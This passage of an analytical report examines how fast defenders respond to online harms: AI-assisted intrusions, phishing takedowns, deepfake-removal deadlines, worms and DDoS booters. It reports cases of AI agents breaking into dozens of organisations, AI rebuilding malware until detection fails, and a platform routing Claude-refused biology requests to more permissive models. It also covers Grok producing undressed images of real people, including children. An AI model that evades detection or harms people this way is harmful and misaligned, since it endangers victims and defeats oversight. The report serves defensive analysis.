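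These figures can all be right, because they measure different things. Garrity counts each of 495 flaws once. CrowdStrike counts acts of exploitation, so one flaw that hundreds of people try on the first day can outweigh many that attackers start using months later. Some of that early activity is not hostile. After researchers published code for a Linux flaw in April 2026, about 94 per cent of the events CrowdStrike saw in the first 24 hours looked like people testing the code, though it also found attackers linked to Belarus using the flaw just over 20 hours after disclosure. Mandiant's figure is a mean, so a few flaws that attackers used in secret for a long time can pull it down.

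Garrity's data on the trend are also mixed. The median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, but the share of flaws that attackers were already using by publication day also fell, from 28.93 to 23.43 per cent. Attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025, even though the number of published flaws had grown by 45 per cent in six months. These counts may rise, since evidence of an attack often surfaces late.

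If AI were helping attackers exploit new flaws much faster, the number of early attacks should have grown. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI's help, or 1.3 per cent, which is close to the rate for all flaws. Garrity calls AI's impact "real but modest". That assessment is somewhat more credible because alarm would help VulnCheck sell its data.

CrowdStrike reports that exploitation was speeding up before today's most advanced AI models appeared, and expects those models to speed it up further. The 2026 edition of its report can't show how much has changed because it includes automated attacks for the first time, as SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) points out. Verizon's announcement claims that AI is accelerating attacks "from months to hours". But according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026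 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers think attackers' growing use of software flaws to get in is due more to organisations falling behind on fixes than to AI. The average time to install a fix had grown by almost two weeks.

The median of 80 days is little reassurance to someone setting a response time. Defenders had no warning for nearly a quarter of the flaws in Garrity's data, so they had to rely on detection and response to deal with the first attacks.

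### More victims at the same time

One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. On average, the affiliate stole tokens from another organisation every 51 minutes.

In another of Anthropic's cases, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, an average of one every 3.2 hours or so. After finding one approach that worked, the attacker repeated it with small changes for each company. If each attack took two to three hours, they could have run one after another, but only by continuing day and night, which is easy for software and very hard for one person. The attacker wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

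A third attacker, a French-speaking activist working alone, went after 42 targets, including political parties and media organisations, and broke into at least 14. Anthropic judges that campaigns like these would have needed teams of skilled people a year earlier. The attackers still chose the targets and reviewed what they had stolen, but they no longer had to do each break-in themselves.

Fraud can grow in the same way without any single deception becoming faster. A Chinese company used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. That averages around 117 messages a minute, but only about 94 per person over the two weeks, and the victims still chatted and paid at a human pace. Each day's delay in stopping the operation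 let it reach about 1,800 more people, if they arrived evenly.

Influence operations can produce content quickly without causing harm quickly. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites. On one day in September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. The network produced at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, most of which attracted little visible interest. In Bangladesh, one person working alone produced false political stories and scheduled videos on YouTube weeks or months ahead. Closing the Claude accounts stops new stories, but YouTube has to remove the videos already scheduled.

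Attackers can also reach many victims quickly without AI. CrowdStrike reports that one criminal group compromised more than 300 software components in a single day, and that another campaign used stolen access to send nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes. Ordinary scripts can repeat an identical action at that rate. Anthropic's cases are different because the agents adjusted to each victim's systems, a task that used to require a person. These cases show that one operator can now do this against dozens of organisations, but they don't show how many operators do.

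### Recovery after detection

The clearest example of AI helping attackers recover from detection is a Russian espionage operation. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malicious software and, when one did, rebuilt the software until it went unnoticed again. Detection normally delays an attacker, because someone has to develop a replacement. Anthropic warns that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders can produce them. It doesn't say how long a rebuild took, so this case shows how AI could shorten this delay but not by how much.

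When a developer bans an account, spare accounts may help the attacker more than AI does. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies to train their own models on Claude's answers, a method called distillation. One network that resold access controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned. Later in 2026, Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using for distillation, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

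These campaigns can also switch to a new model quickly. MiniMax, one of the three companies, had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A defence for a new model therefore has to work on the day of release. The 24 hours doesn't measure how quickly an attacker returns after being cut off, because MiniMax still had access.

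In a case from May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave scientists in unsupported countries covert access to American models. The operator recovered by an old method, returning within days and soon holding subscriptions under new identities. The operator then used a newer method, having Claude write much of the code that sent biology requests to more permissive models when Claude would have refused them.

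### Misuse that takes weeks or months

Some attackers have good reason to go slowly. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders in espionage cases remained undiscovered for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days across all cases. Kutscher reports that the overall median had risen from 11 days the year before, probably because attackers had got better at evading defences. When detection takes four months, deciding a few hours sooner to expel the intruder makes little difference.

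The same is true of much weapons-related research. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The work could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain or help someone create one, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the researcher meant harm. It judged the plan to be at a very early stage and Claude's help to be limited. Any harm would depend on laboratory work that takes far longer than a conversation, so recognising the project at all matters more than imposing a ban a few hours sooner.

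A slow project can still contain fast steps. Another user took about an hour to have Claude draft a complete grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. If a developer takes a day on average to respond, a one-hour task has a 96 per cent chance of finishing before the response. The user would still have to do the physical research, but would keep the plan even if the developer then banned the account.

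A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. After a test launch that appears to have failed, its members returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic banned their accounts, but by then they had built simulation tools that worked offline. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The system ran on the service's own computers with other AI models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's development work with Claude but did not stop the surveillance.

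## Taking down phishing sites and AI-generated images

Phishing is the best-measured case of response latency, because researchers have timed both how long fake pages stay online and when victims visit them. None of the main studies separates AI-generated pages from others, but the defender's task is the same for both.

### How long phishing sites stay online

Moore and Clayton (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Current State of Phishing Attack and Defence*, tracked 1,707 ordinary phishing sites reported to PhishTank over eight weeks. Their software checked each site twice an hour until it disappeared. The sites lasted a median of 20 hours and a mean of 58 hours after being reported (their other paper from that year gives a mean of 62). Of these sites, 58 per cent were gone within a day, but 28 per cent lasted more than two days, and one site lasted more than six weeks.

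These lifetimes fit a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow the familiar bell-shaped curve. Moore and Clayton estimated that the logarithm of the lifetime in hours has a mean of 3.009 and a standard deviation of 1.468. The median lifetime is therefore exp(3.009), or 20 hours. On a bell-shaped curve, one value in twenty lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so one site in twenty lasts longer than

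exp(3.009 + 1.645 × 1.468) ≈ 227 hours

or about nine and a half days. One in a hundred lasts almost 26 days. If the lifetimes had the same median but followed an exponential distribution, the slowest one in twenty would last only 3.6 days or more.

A low median lifetime can therefore hide a small share of sites that stay online much longer. In the fitted distribution, the 5 per cent of sites that last longest account for 43 per cent of the total time phishing sites spend online. Halving the lifetime of every site that now disappears within 20 hours would cut that total by less than 4 per cent. Removing every site within two days would cut it by almost 60 per cent but leave the median at 20 hours. A company that judges its takedown team by the median gives the team no reason to make the larger improvement.

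Phishing sites that stay online longer catch more victims, although the evidence from 2007 is thin. Some hijacked web servers had publicly accessible visitor statistics, and Moore and Clayton found usable daily figures for 20 phishing sites. They estimated that a site catches about 25 people if it is removed within a day of being reported, and ten more for each further day. At that rate, a site that lasts nine and a half days catches about 110. A fake PayPal page on the website of the Niger Water Basin Authority drew responses steadily for a month and a half, so even a very late takedown would have protected someone.

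Criminals can also make takedowns harder. The rock-phish gang could point each domain name in its emails to any of several hijacked machines that served the fake page, so when an internet provider disconnected one machine, the site moved to another. These domain names lasted 94 hours on average. The gang then began rotating each name through fresh sets of five machines, and names in this newer system lasted 454 hours, or almost 19 days. Moore and Clayton attribute much of the increase to a few imitated companies that did not respond at all.

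The gang added many new machines on days when providers removed many of its original ones (correlation 0.74). Removals of machines and domain names were almost unrelated (0.06), which suggests that providers and registrars rarely worked together. Even after a registrar suspended a name, providers' stored copies of the address could keep the site reachable for most of a day. These are all execution delays, which faster detection would not have shortened.

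### Shorter medians, similar means

*7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 286,237 phishing addresses checked every 30 minutes over five months. The addresses came from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body that collects reports. The median lifetime after a report was 5.46 hours and the mean was 54 hours. The median was almost three-quarters lower than in 2007, but the mean was only 7 per cent lower. It looks as if the quick removals have become much quicker but the slow ones have not.

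The comparison is rough because the 2007 study grouped duplicate reports by site, while the 2025 study counted individual addresses. The 2025 study's published averages also seem inconsistent. Lee and colleagues give a mean of 55.89 hours for the 18 per cent of addresses that Google's blocklist caught and 35.96 hours for the rest, which would make the overall mean about 40 hours, not the published 54.

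A page's disappearance also does not always mean that it was taken down. In two-thirds of cases the domain name had stopped working, and in 27 per cent the page was missing from a server that still responded. Criminals can cause both by abandoning or deleting their own sites. Pages imitating the US Postal Service had a median lifetime of 1.76 hours, against 8.68 hours for pages imitating Facebook, which Lee and colleagues interpret as a sign that attackers who pose as delivery companies work fast and move on. If so, attackers' own behaviour explains part of the improvement since 2007. About 3 per cent of the addresses came back online after failing three checks in a row.

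Lee and colleagues also report that pages whose appearance changed more than 100 times lasted a median of 17 days, compared with 1.93 hours for pages that changed once. They conclude that changing a page's appearance helps it escape detection, but the evidence is weak. The software checked pages only every half hour, so a page had to survive at least two days for 100 changes to be recorded. Longer-lived pages would therefore show more changes even if the changes didn't help them escape detection.

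### When the victims arrive

A phishing page's lifetime shows how long it could do harm, but not when the harm occurred. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) observed victims through the server records of one large financial company (PayPal, according to Lee and colleagues). Many phishing pages load images or scripts from the company they imitate, or send people on to its real website afterwards, and the company's servers record each of these requests. The researchers collected these records from October 2018 to September 2019.

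The researchers counted 4.8 million visits by customers the company could recognise. These came from fewer people, because the average victim loaded 2.43 pages. The timeline includes only customers whose accounts were later broken into or used for fraud, so nearly all of them had probably typed in their passwords. Times in the table are averages, measured from when a phishing feed first listed the page.

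| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 h 42 min before detection | First visit by someone other than a victim, probably the attacker testing the page |
| 8 h 44 min before detection | First victim |
| 0 | Detection |
| About 7 h after detection | Browser warnings reach their full effect |
| 12 h 26 min after detection | Last victim |

The average attack thus ran for 21 hours from first to last victim, and detection came almost nine hours in. By then, 62.73 per cent of the victims had visited. Elsewhere in the paper, the share that came after detection is 37.73 per cent, possibly a typo for 37.27, which would bring the total to 100. A takedown that took effect at the moment of detection would therefore have protected at most 37 or 38 per cent of the victims.

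Browser warnings protected many later visitors. Chrome, Safari, Firefox and Microsoft's browsers check each address against a list of known phishing pages and show a warning instead of the page if it matches. Oest and colleagues compared victims who used these browsers with victims across all browsers, before and after detection. Attacks were 71.51 per cent as successful as before one hour after detection, and 43.55 per cent as successful after two hours. From the seventh hour the figure stayed below 10 per cent. Warnings can work within hours, even when the page stays up for days, because the list can spread to millions of browsers without help from the web host.

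There is more time to save in the nine hours before detection, but relying on victims' complaints won't save much of it. In a month of phishing emails that customers forwarded to the company, the first complaint came an average of 9.62 hours after the first email arrived. The company could detect an attack sooner from its own server records, because the attacker's test visit and the first victim's visit both leave traces there.

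### More time to secure accounts than to remove pages

In the PayPal data, fraudulent transactions came an average of 5.19 days after the victim's visit. The earliest took less than an hour, and about 4 per cent came after more than two weeks. If the delays followed an exponential distribution with that mean, which they do only roughly, about 82 per cent of the transactions would come more than a day after the visit. A company that reset passwords within a day of each visit could prevent most of the fraud. A takedown that took a day, however, would come after the average attack had reached its last victim.

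Late resets have some value too, because the passwords of 64 per cent of the defrauded customers appeared in public collections of stolen data after an average of 6.92 days, giving other criminals a chance to use them. During the study, Oest and colleagues reported tens of thousands of visits to the company so that it could secure the accounts, and the company later adopted the method permanently.

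The method depends on phishing sites loading material from the company's servers, and attackers who learn of it can copy the images instead. It could detect about 39 per cent of the web hosts known to imitate the company. It also misses victims whom the company cannot recognise. At least 7.42 per cent of recognised visitors suffered a fraudulent transaction, and the true share is probably higher.

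The 21-hour figure also describes a single attack page better than a determined campaign. When the researchers grouped pages by domain, the average campaign lasted 13.55 days. The largest tenth of campaigns accounted for 89 per cent of recognised visits. One of them ran for 259 days on a hijacked domain, and another drew almost 50,000 visits in one day. The researchers reported several large campaigns by hand, but by the time a browser blocklist included an address, the attackers had often moved to a new one on the same server, so blocking one address at a time achieved little. Blocking the whole domain would have worked better, but on a hijacked domain it would also block the legitimate owner's pages.

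### Why browser warnings come late

A second experiment measured how quickly reported pages appear on the browser lists. For *PhishTime*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020) put up 2,862 harmless imitations of PayPal pages over nine months and reported them to the companies behind the lists. Simple pages appeared on the lists after an average of 55 minutes. Common evasion tricks, some as basic as a shortened link, raised the average to as much as 2 hours 58 minutes, and pages that used certain scripts never appeared. The researchers estimated that a delay on this scale leads to up to 20 per cent more victims.

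Some of that time is spent avoiding false positives. A mistaken warning can cut off a legitimate business, so an automated visitor usually has to confirm that a page is phishing before it joins a list. Attackers exploit this check by showing the automated visitor a harmless page. Reports that include a screenshot can speed up the decision, since the list's operator no longer has to load the fake page.

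However, Google's list caught only 18.4 per cent of the phishing addresses in the 2025 study. Listing took a median of 5.8 hours and a mean of 4.5 days, and 84 per cent of the listings came after the page had already gone. Lee and colleagues suggest this is partly because Google is not a member of the APWG and doesn't receive its reports. If so, sharing the reports would save far more time than speeding up the checks.

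The list can have poor coverage in the 2025 figures and still cut the success of attacks by more than 90 per cent in the PayPal data, partly because the two studies weigh pages differently. In the 2025 figures, an address that nobody visits counts as much as one with thousands of victims, and Lee and colleagues think Google gives priority to the pages that do the most damage. PayPal is also heavily defended, so its results may be better than average.

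### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

Fake intimate images are a newer problem for takedowns. AI tools can turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual image in moments, and the person shown may not learn of it until others have seen it. The Take It Down Act, a US law against publishing intimate images without consent, covers both real and AI-generated images. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026). *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, gives the civil penalty as $53,088 per violation.

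The 48 hours start only when the platform receives a valid request, so they exclude the time the victim takes to discover the image and prepare the request. According to the National Law Review, a valid request needs a signature, enough information to find the image and a statement that the requester believes in good faith that it was posted without consent. The duty to remove copies covers only identical ones. If someone crops the image or uses an AI tool to make a new one from the same photograph, the victim would probably have to file another request and wait again.

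There appear to be no public figures yet on how quickly platforms remove images under the Act. The available evidence concerns the forms for making requests. In the week enforcement began, the FTC warned 12 companies that they did not seem to offer a lawful removal process, according to GRC Report's *FTC Escalates Take It Down Enforcement With New Warnings*. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times that month, which tests whether victims can submit a request but not how quickly platforms act on it. By September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how victims could complain about a missed deadline.

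Platforms should be able to provide better data on removal times. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) tells platforms to be ready to prove compliance and suggests numbering each request so that victims can track it. A platform that does this will have the time of every request and removal. Publishing the median and 95th-percentile time from request to removal, along with the time from posting to request, would show whether the law works.

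Truong and colleagues estimated from European records that in 2024, TikTok took an average of six days from posting to remove intimate images shared without consent, compared with four days for harassment and 54 for fraud. As with other illegal content, most of the six days probably passed before anyone reported the image, so a 48-hour limit would do little to shorten the delay except in the slowest cases.

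Average response times from these records can mislead because they depend on which posts the data includes. *Automated Transparency* (2024), a study of the same European database, found a mean of 3.9 days from posting to action for material posted after the database opened in September 2023, and 458 days for material posted earlier. This gap comes from how posts entered the data rather than from a hundredfold speed-up by platforms. Newer posts were included only if a platform acted on them before the study ended, which lowered their average, while older posts were included only if they had survived until the database opened, which raised theirs.

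### What a shorter deadline would prevent

In 2026, India adopted a much shorter limit of a few hours. Whether the difference between a few hours and 48 hours matters depends on how quickly a post does its harm. Schneider and Rizoiu use a post's half-life, the time it takes to draw half its direct reactions, and cite estimates of 24 minutes for Twitter, 105 minutes for Facebook, 20 hours for Instagram and 8.8 days for YouTube.

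Their model assumes that reactions arrive quickly at first and then tail off slowly. The share of direct reactions still to come when a post reaches age T is

s(T) = (c/(T + c))^θ

where c is a short initial wait, which they set at 30 seconds, and θ describes how fast people lose interest. Setting s to one half gives a half-life of c × (2^(1/θ) − 1). Removal at age T cuts a post's direct follow-ups from n to n_T = n × (1 − s(T)), so the share of harm prevented along the whole chain is

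(n − n_T)/(1 − n_T)

For #climatescam, θ is about 0.25, so 13.6 per cent of the direct reactions are still to come after 24 hours. Removal then lowers the number of direct follow-ups from 0.75 to 0.648, which gives the 29 per cent reduction at that deadline. The same formula gives results for others:

| Removal after posting | Harm prevented, #climatescam | Harm prevented, #americafirst |
|---|---|---|
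| 10 minutes | 58% | 30% |
| 1 hour | 47% | 23% |
| 3 hours | 41% | 19% |
| 24 hours | 29% | 13% |
| 48 hours | 26% | 12% |

Cutting the deadline from 48 hours to 24 prevents very little extra harm on a platform this fast. Cutting it to three hours prevents more, though most of the harm under #americafirst would still happen. Removal can prevent more harm on a slower platform. With a half-life of 20 hours and n at 0.75, removal after 20 hours would prevent 60 per cent of the chain.

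The table measures time from posting, but the legal limits run from the request. If a victim finds the image after five days and the platform then uses its full 48 hours, removal prevents 20 per cent of the harm at the #climatescam values. Removal within three hours prevents 21 per cent. Helping victims find images sooner, or scanning for known images before anyone asks, would prevent much more harm than shortening the deadline.

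Rizoiu and Schneider (2023) say in *Can human moderators ever really rein in harmful online content*, an article for general readers, that moderation after 24 hours could still cut harmful follow-ups by up to 50 per cent, which is the top of the 15 to 50 per cent range for #climatescam. They treat 24 hours as the limit in European law, but Truong and colleagues point out that the EU's Digital Services Act sets no deadline in hours and only requires platforms to act "expeditiously".

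The model may fit intimate images poorly. Schneider and Rizoiu fitted it to political posts and assumed that harmful and harmless posts on a topic spread alike. The harm from an intimate image depends more on who sees it than on how often it is reposted, and a single copy that reaches a victim's school or employer can do great damage months later. Late removal could therefore prevent more harm than the table indicates. However, a platform cannot recall copies that people have saved or sent privately.

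### Grok and the limits of removing one image at a time

Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people, including children, so that they appeared in bikinis or otherwise undressed. According to the news site Techdirt, Musk at first joined in by having Grok put his own head on such a picture. After the media pointed out that users were doing this to children, he warned that people who used Grok that way would "suffer consequences". Police later arrested several users for making child sexual abuse material with Grok, in some cases after reports from X. Other people sued xAI.

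The removal duty in the Take It Down Act was not yet in force, but it would have been a poor fit anyway because it works one request at a time while the tool can keep producing images. Switching off the feature stops new images at once. If a tool adds 1,000 unlawful images an hour and the platform removes each one 48 hours after posting, 48,000 are online at any moment. A three-hour limit reduces that to 3,000, but the tool still adds 24,000 images a day, each of which someone has to find and report.

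Musk's companies controlled both the tool and the platform, so they did not need to persuade an outside host or registrar to act. The delay that mattered was the time they took to decide to restrict the feature after learning what users were doing. Threatening or arresting users may deter others, but it leaves the tool available. For an AI developer in this position, the useful measure is the time from the first credible report of a pattern of abuse to an effective restriction on all users.

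Lawmakers can also ban the tools themselves. Minnesota passed a ban on "nudification" technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. Mike Masnick of Techdirt condemns such apps and Grok's part in spreading the practice, but he thinks the law is so broad that xAI is right. Banning the tools acts before any harm occurs, but a ban that is too broad also stops lawful uses of the same software.

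### Whether short deadlines cause wrongful removals

Critics of removal deadlines argue that they push platforms to delete lawful material, and the Take It Down Act does create that incentive. A platform risks a $53,088 penalty if it fails to remove an image the law covers, but according to Mondaq it is protected from liability if it removes in good faith an image that turns out not to qualify. If the regulator pursues every failure, leaving up an image that a reviewer thinks has only a 1 per cent chance of being covered carries an expected penalty of about $530, and few single posts are worth that much to a platform.

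France's Constitutional Council accepted a version of this argument in 2020, when it struck down a law that gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content. It reasoned that illegality often isn't obvious and that the deadline left no time to wait for a judge. The council based its ruling on the principle of freedom of expression, without relying on a count of wrongful removals.

The closest thing to a count comes from a report by the Future of Free Speech project, which Truong and colleagues use in their audit. The project tracked comments on Facebook and YouTube in three countries for two weeks in June and July 2023 and assessed whether those that disappeared had been legal.

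| Country and platform | Comments that disappeared | Share of these that were legal |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.6% | 99.7% |
| France, Facebook | 1.2% | 92.1% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.5% | 94.6% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.5% | 98.9% |
| France, YouTube | 7.2% | 87.5% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.1% | 94.6% |

Germany had a 24-hour rule for obviously illegal content at the time, and on both platforms it had the highest share of legal comments among those that disappeared, as the critics would predict. But on Facebook, comments disappeared in Germany at only half the French rate, although France's deadline had never taken effect. The figures also include comments that their own authors deleted, and platforms may remove legal comments, such as spam, for breaking their own rules. So although the table shows that most of the comments that disappeared were legal, it doesn't show that a deadline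 was the cause.

A longer deadline also doesn't necessarily lead to a more careful decision. Schneider and Rizoiu cite an estimate that each moderator at the major platforms handles 600 to 800 reports a day, which leaves 36 to 48 seconds per report in an eight-hour shift. Under a 48-hour limit, then, a report can spend nearly all of that time in a queue. A platform could meet a shorter limit by hiring more reviewers, without giving each report less attention. If it keeps the same staff and automates the decision instead, errors may well increase.

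Extra review time is probably more useful for hate speech than for intimate images. Judging whether a comment is illegal can take knowledge of national law and local context, so time for a second opinion helps. Whether an intimate image is unlawful usually depends on consent, which reviewers can't determine from the image, so they have to rely mainly on the requester's signed statement. An extra day would probably catch few mistakes unless the platform used it to contact the person who posted the image.

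Truong and colleagues recommend removing only obvious cases immediately and making doubtful posts less visible while someone reviews them. For intimate images, a platform could go further and hide a reported image completely until it has decided whether to remove it. If it hid the image within ten minutes of the request and took two days to decide, the image would stop spreading on that platform almost two days earlier than if the platform left it up until a 48-hour deadline. A lawful image hidden by mistake would be back online after two days.

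## Stopping worms and botnets

Unlike a fake bank page, which harms only the people who visit it, a worm copies itself from machine to machine, so the number of victims can double while the defender is still reading the first alert. Attackers often use worms to build a botnet, a group of infected machines that they control remotely. They can then rent the machines out, steal passwords from them, or use them all to flood one website with traffic, which is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack.

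In most botnets, each infected machine regularly contacts a command server for instructions. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the machines pass instructions to one another, so the botnet doesn't depend on any single server. To take down a botnet, police and companies can seize the servers or the domain names that lead to them. They can also redirect the machines' requests to a server that defenders run, a technique called sinkholing. Arrests may stop the operators from rebuilding. None of these measures removes the malicious software, so someone still has to clean each machine.

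### How soon defenders must contain a worm

On 19 July 2001, the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. Most of their owners took 16 days to fix the flaw the worm used. Moore, Shannon and colleagues concluded in *Internet Quarantine* (2003) that repairs would always come too late to stop such an outbreak. They asked instead how quickly defenders would have to block traffic between infected and healthy machines.

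Their model follows the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, i:

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here β is the rate at which one infected machine reaches vulnerable ones. A worm that tries addresses at random has β = rN/2³², where r is the number of addresses it probes per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines and 2³² is the number of possible addresses. With 10 probes a second and 360,000 vulnerable machines, an infected machine finds a vulnerable one about every 20 minutes.

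The researchers simulated each outbreak at least 100 times and reported the infection level that 95 per cent of runs were still below after 24 hours. They chose this measure over the average because a worm that makes a few lucky guesses early spreads much faster. Four hours into an unchecked outbreak, the average infection level was 55 per cent of vulnerable machines, but the 95th percentile was 80 per cent.

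One study compared two ways of blocking a worm. With address blacklisting, defenders block each infected machine separately. This held infections to 1 per cent if defenders reacted in under 20 minutes, because most infected machines were blocked before they infected another. When the reaction took two hours, the worm infected every vulnerable machine within the day. With content filtering, defenders block any traffic that matches the worm's code, so the first infection gives them enough information to block the rest. This gave them up to two hours to react.

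Reaction time in this model runs from infection until the block takes effect, so it is the same as response latency. The simulated worm spread faster than the real one. At 10 probes a second, its infections doubled about every 14 minutes, while Code-Red's measured doubling time was 37 minutes. If the limits on reaction time scale with the doubling time, defenders against the real worm would have had about 53 minutes to blacklist each machine, or more than five hours to start filtering.

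Faster worms leave less time to respond. If a worm sends 100 probes a second, holding infections to 10 per cent requires blacklisting within 3 minutes or filtering within 18 minutes. (The paper elsewhere also gives 18 minutes for a 1 per cent limit, but scaling down the Code-Red result suggests about 12.) At 1,000 probes a second, even filtering has to start within 2 minutes.

Filtering also depends on every copy of the worm looking alike. If the code changes with each infection, defenders may need a new filter for every machine, and filtering then works no better than blacklisting. An attacker might vary the code this way using AI agents like those that rebuilt a Russian group's malicious software until security products missed it.

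### Why speed cannot make up for gaps in coverage

These limits apply to a defence in which every machine on the internet takes part. To test more realistic arrangements, Moore, Shannon and colleagues modelled the 11,582 networks that made up the internet on the day Code-Red spread. They kept the two-hour reaction time and the filtering fixed, and varied which networks took part.

When 75 per cent of customer networks filtered traffic at their own borders, the worm could still reach more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filtering by only the 40 best-connected internet providers kept that share below 5 per cent. Large providers carry traffic between other networks, so the top ten alone could intercept nearly 90 per cent of the paths between vulnerable machines.

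Against a worm that sends 100 probes a second, the top 100 providers, which together covered 98.9 per cent of the paths, could not keep infections below 18 per cent however fast they reacted. If the remaining gaps were spread evenly, the worm would still double about every two hours, multiplying infections more than a thousandfold in a day. A defender who already reacts within seconds gains nothing by reacting faster and has to close the gaps instead.

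Defenders can also slow the worm. *Internet Quarantine* describes a proposal to limit how often each machine may contact addresses that are new to it. If every machine had such a limit, worms could spread up to ten times more slowly without much disruption to legitimate use. At best, this would extend a two-minute deadline to 20 minutes, and the worm would still spread exponentially.

### Slammer and Mirai

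Slammer appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 and infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, counted about 75,000 infected addresses in the first half-hour and thought the true number was higher. The worm fitted into a single 404-byte packet and did not wait for replies, so each infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. Early on, infected machines averaged about 4,000 probes a second each.

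*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), a preliminary report by the same researchers, gives a doubling time of 8.5 seconds for the number of infected machines. At that rate, one infected machine becomes 75,000 in about 2 minutes 20 seconds, and responding one minute earlier means dealing with less than a hundredth as many. No person can read an alert and approve a response in that time.

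Many sites responded within an hour by blocking the port that Slammer used. This relieved their overloaded networks but came far too late to limit the number of infections. Slammer was unusually easy to block because hardly any important traffic used that port. Blocking a port that carries web traffic could have done more harm than the worm. An automatic defence that acts within seconds therefore needs a very low rate of false positives, or a block that it can quickly reverse.

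The Slammer worm carried no code to steal or destroy anything, but it overloaded networks so badly that airlines cancelled flights and cash machines stopped working. Months earlier, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw the worm exploited, and machines with the fix were safe no matter how fast the worm spread.

Mirai, which appeared on 1 August 2016, infected home routers, cameras and video recorders by trying common passwords. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked it by watching 4.7 million internet addresses for its distinctive probes. They saw 834 devices scanning for new victims within the first minute, 11,000 infected within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. Infections doubled about every two and a half minutes at first, then about every eight hours, so no single rate fits these counts, including the paper's doubling time of about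 75 minutes.

A response within ten minutes would therefore have come after the fastest growth. The first public reports of Mirai appeared on 31 August, a month after it began, and it became widely known only when it attacked large websites in mid-September. By then it controlled 200,000 to 300,000 devices, and it briefly reached 600,000 in late November.

Each device infected with Mirai sent the addresses and passwords of possible victims to a report server. A separate program then logged in to those devices and installed the malicious software, while a command server sent the botnet its targets. Cutting off these servers would have interrupted the spread and the attacks. But at the end of September, Mirai's source code became public, and other criminals set up their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of command servers that shared no infrastructure, so removing one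 group would have left the rest running.

Action by internet providers may have worked better. By late February 2017, the botnet had shrunk to about 100,000 devices. The number in Telefónica Colombia's network, which had held the most, fell by 98.5 per cent between September and February. The researchers take this as a sign that some providers had acted. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the device could be infected again if its owner kept the old password.

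### DDoS-for-hire sites that returned within days

Websites known as booters sell DDoS attacks to people with little technical skill, often for about $20 a month. A typical attack lasts five to ten minutes, which is too short for a takedown to stop it, so police try to keep the service from launching more.

On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating. A second wave on 5 May 2023 took 13 domains from 11 booters, nine of which had already lost domains in December. For *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) worked with the police and could measure the results unusually well. They visited booters every week, ran the page that visitors to the seized domains saw, and followed the operators' announcements on Telegram.

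Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 returned, after a median of 19 hours and a mean of 66. After the second wave, all 11 returned, after a median of 42 hours. Some operators had spare domains ready, and most of those returning after the first wave chose names similar to their old ones so that customers could find them. Even so, the new sites attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits.

Vu and colleagues used four datasets to measure the number of attacks. Two came from decoy machines that record attempts to exploit them, one from the security company Netscout, and one from figures that booters publish about themselves. They used a statistical model to estimate how far attacks in the first wave fell below the level predicted from the trend and the season.

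| Dataset | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Fall below the predicted level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| Netscout, attack type that booters favour | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own figures | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

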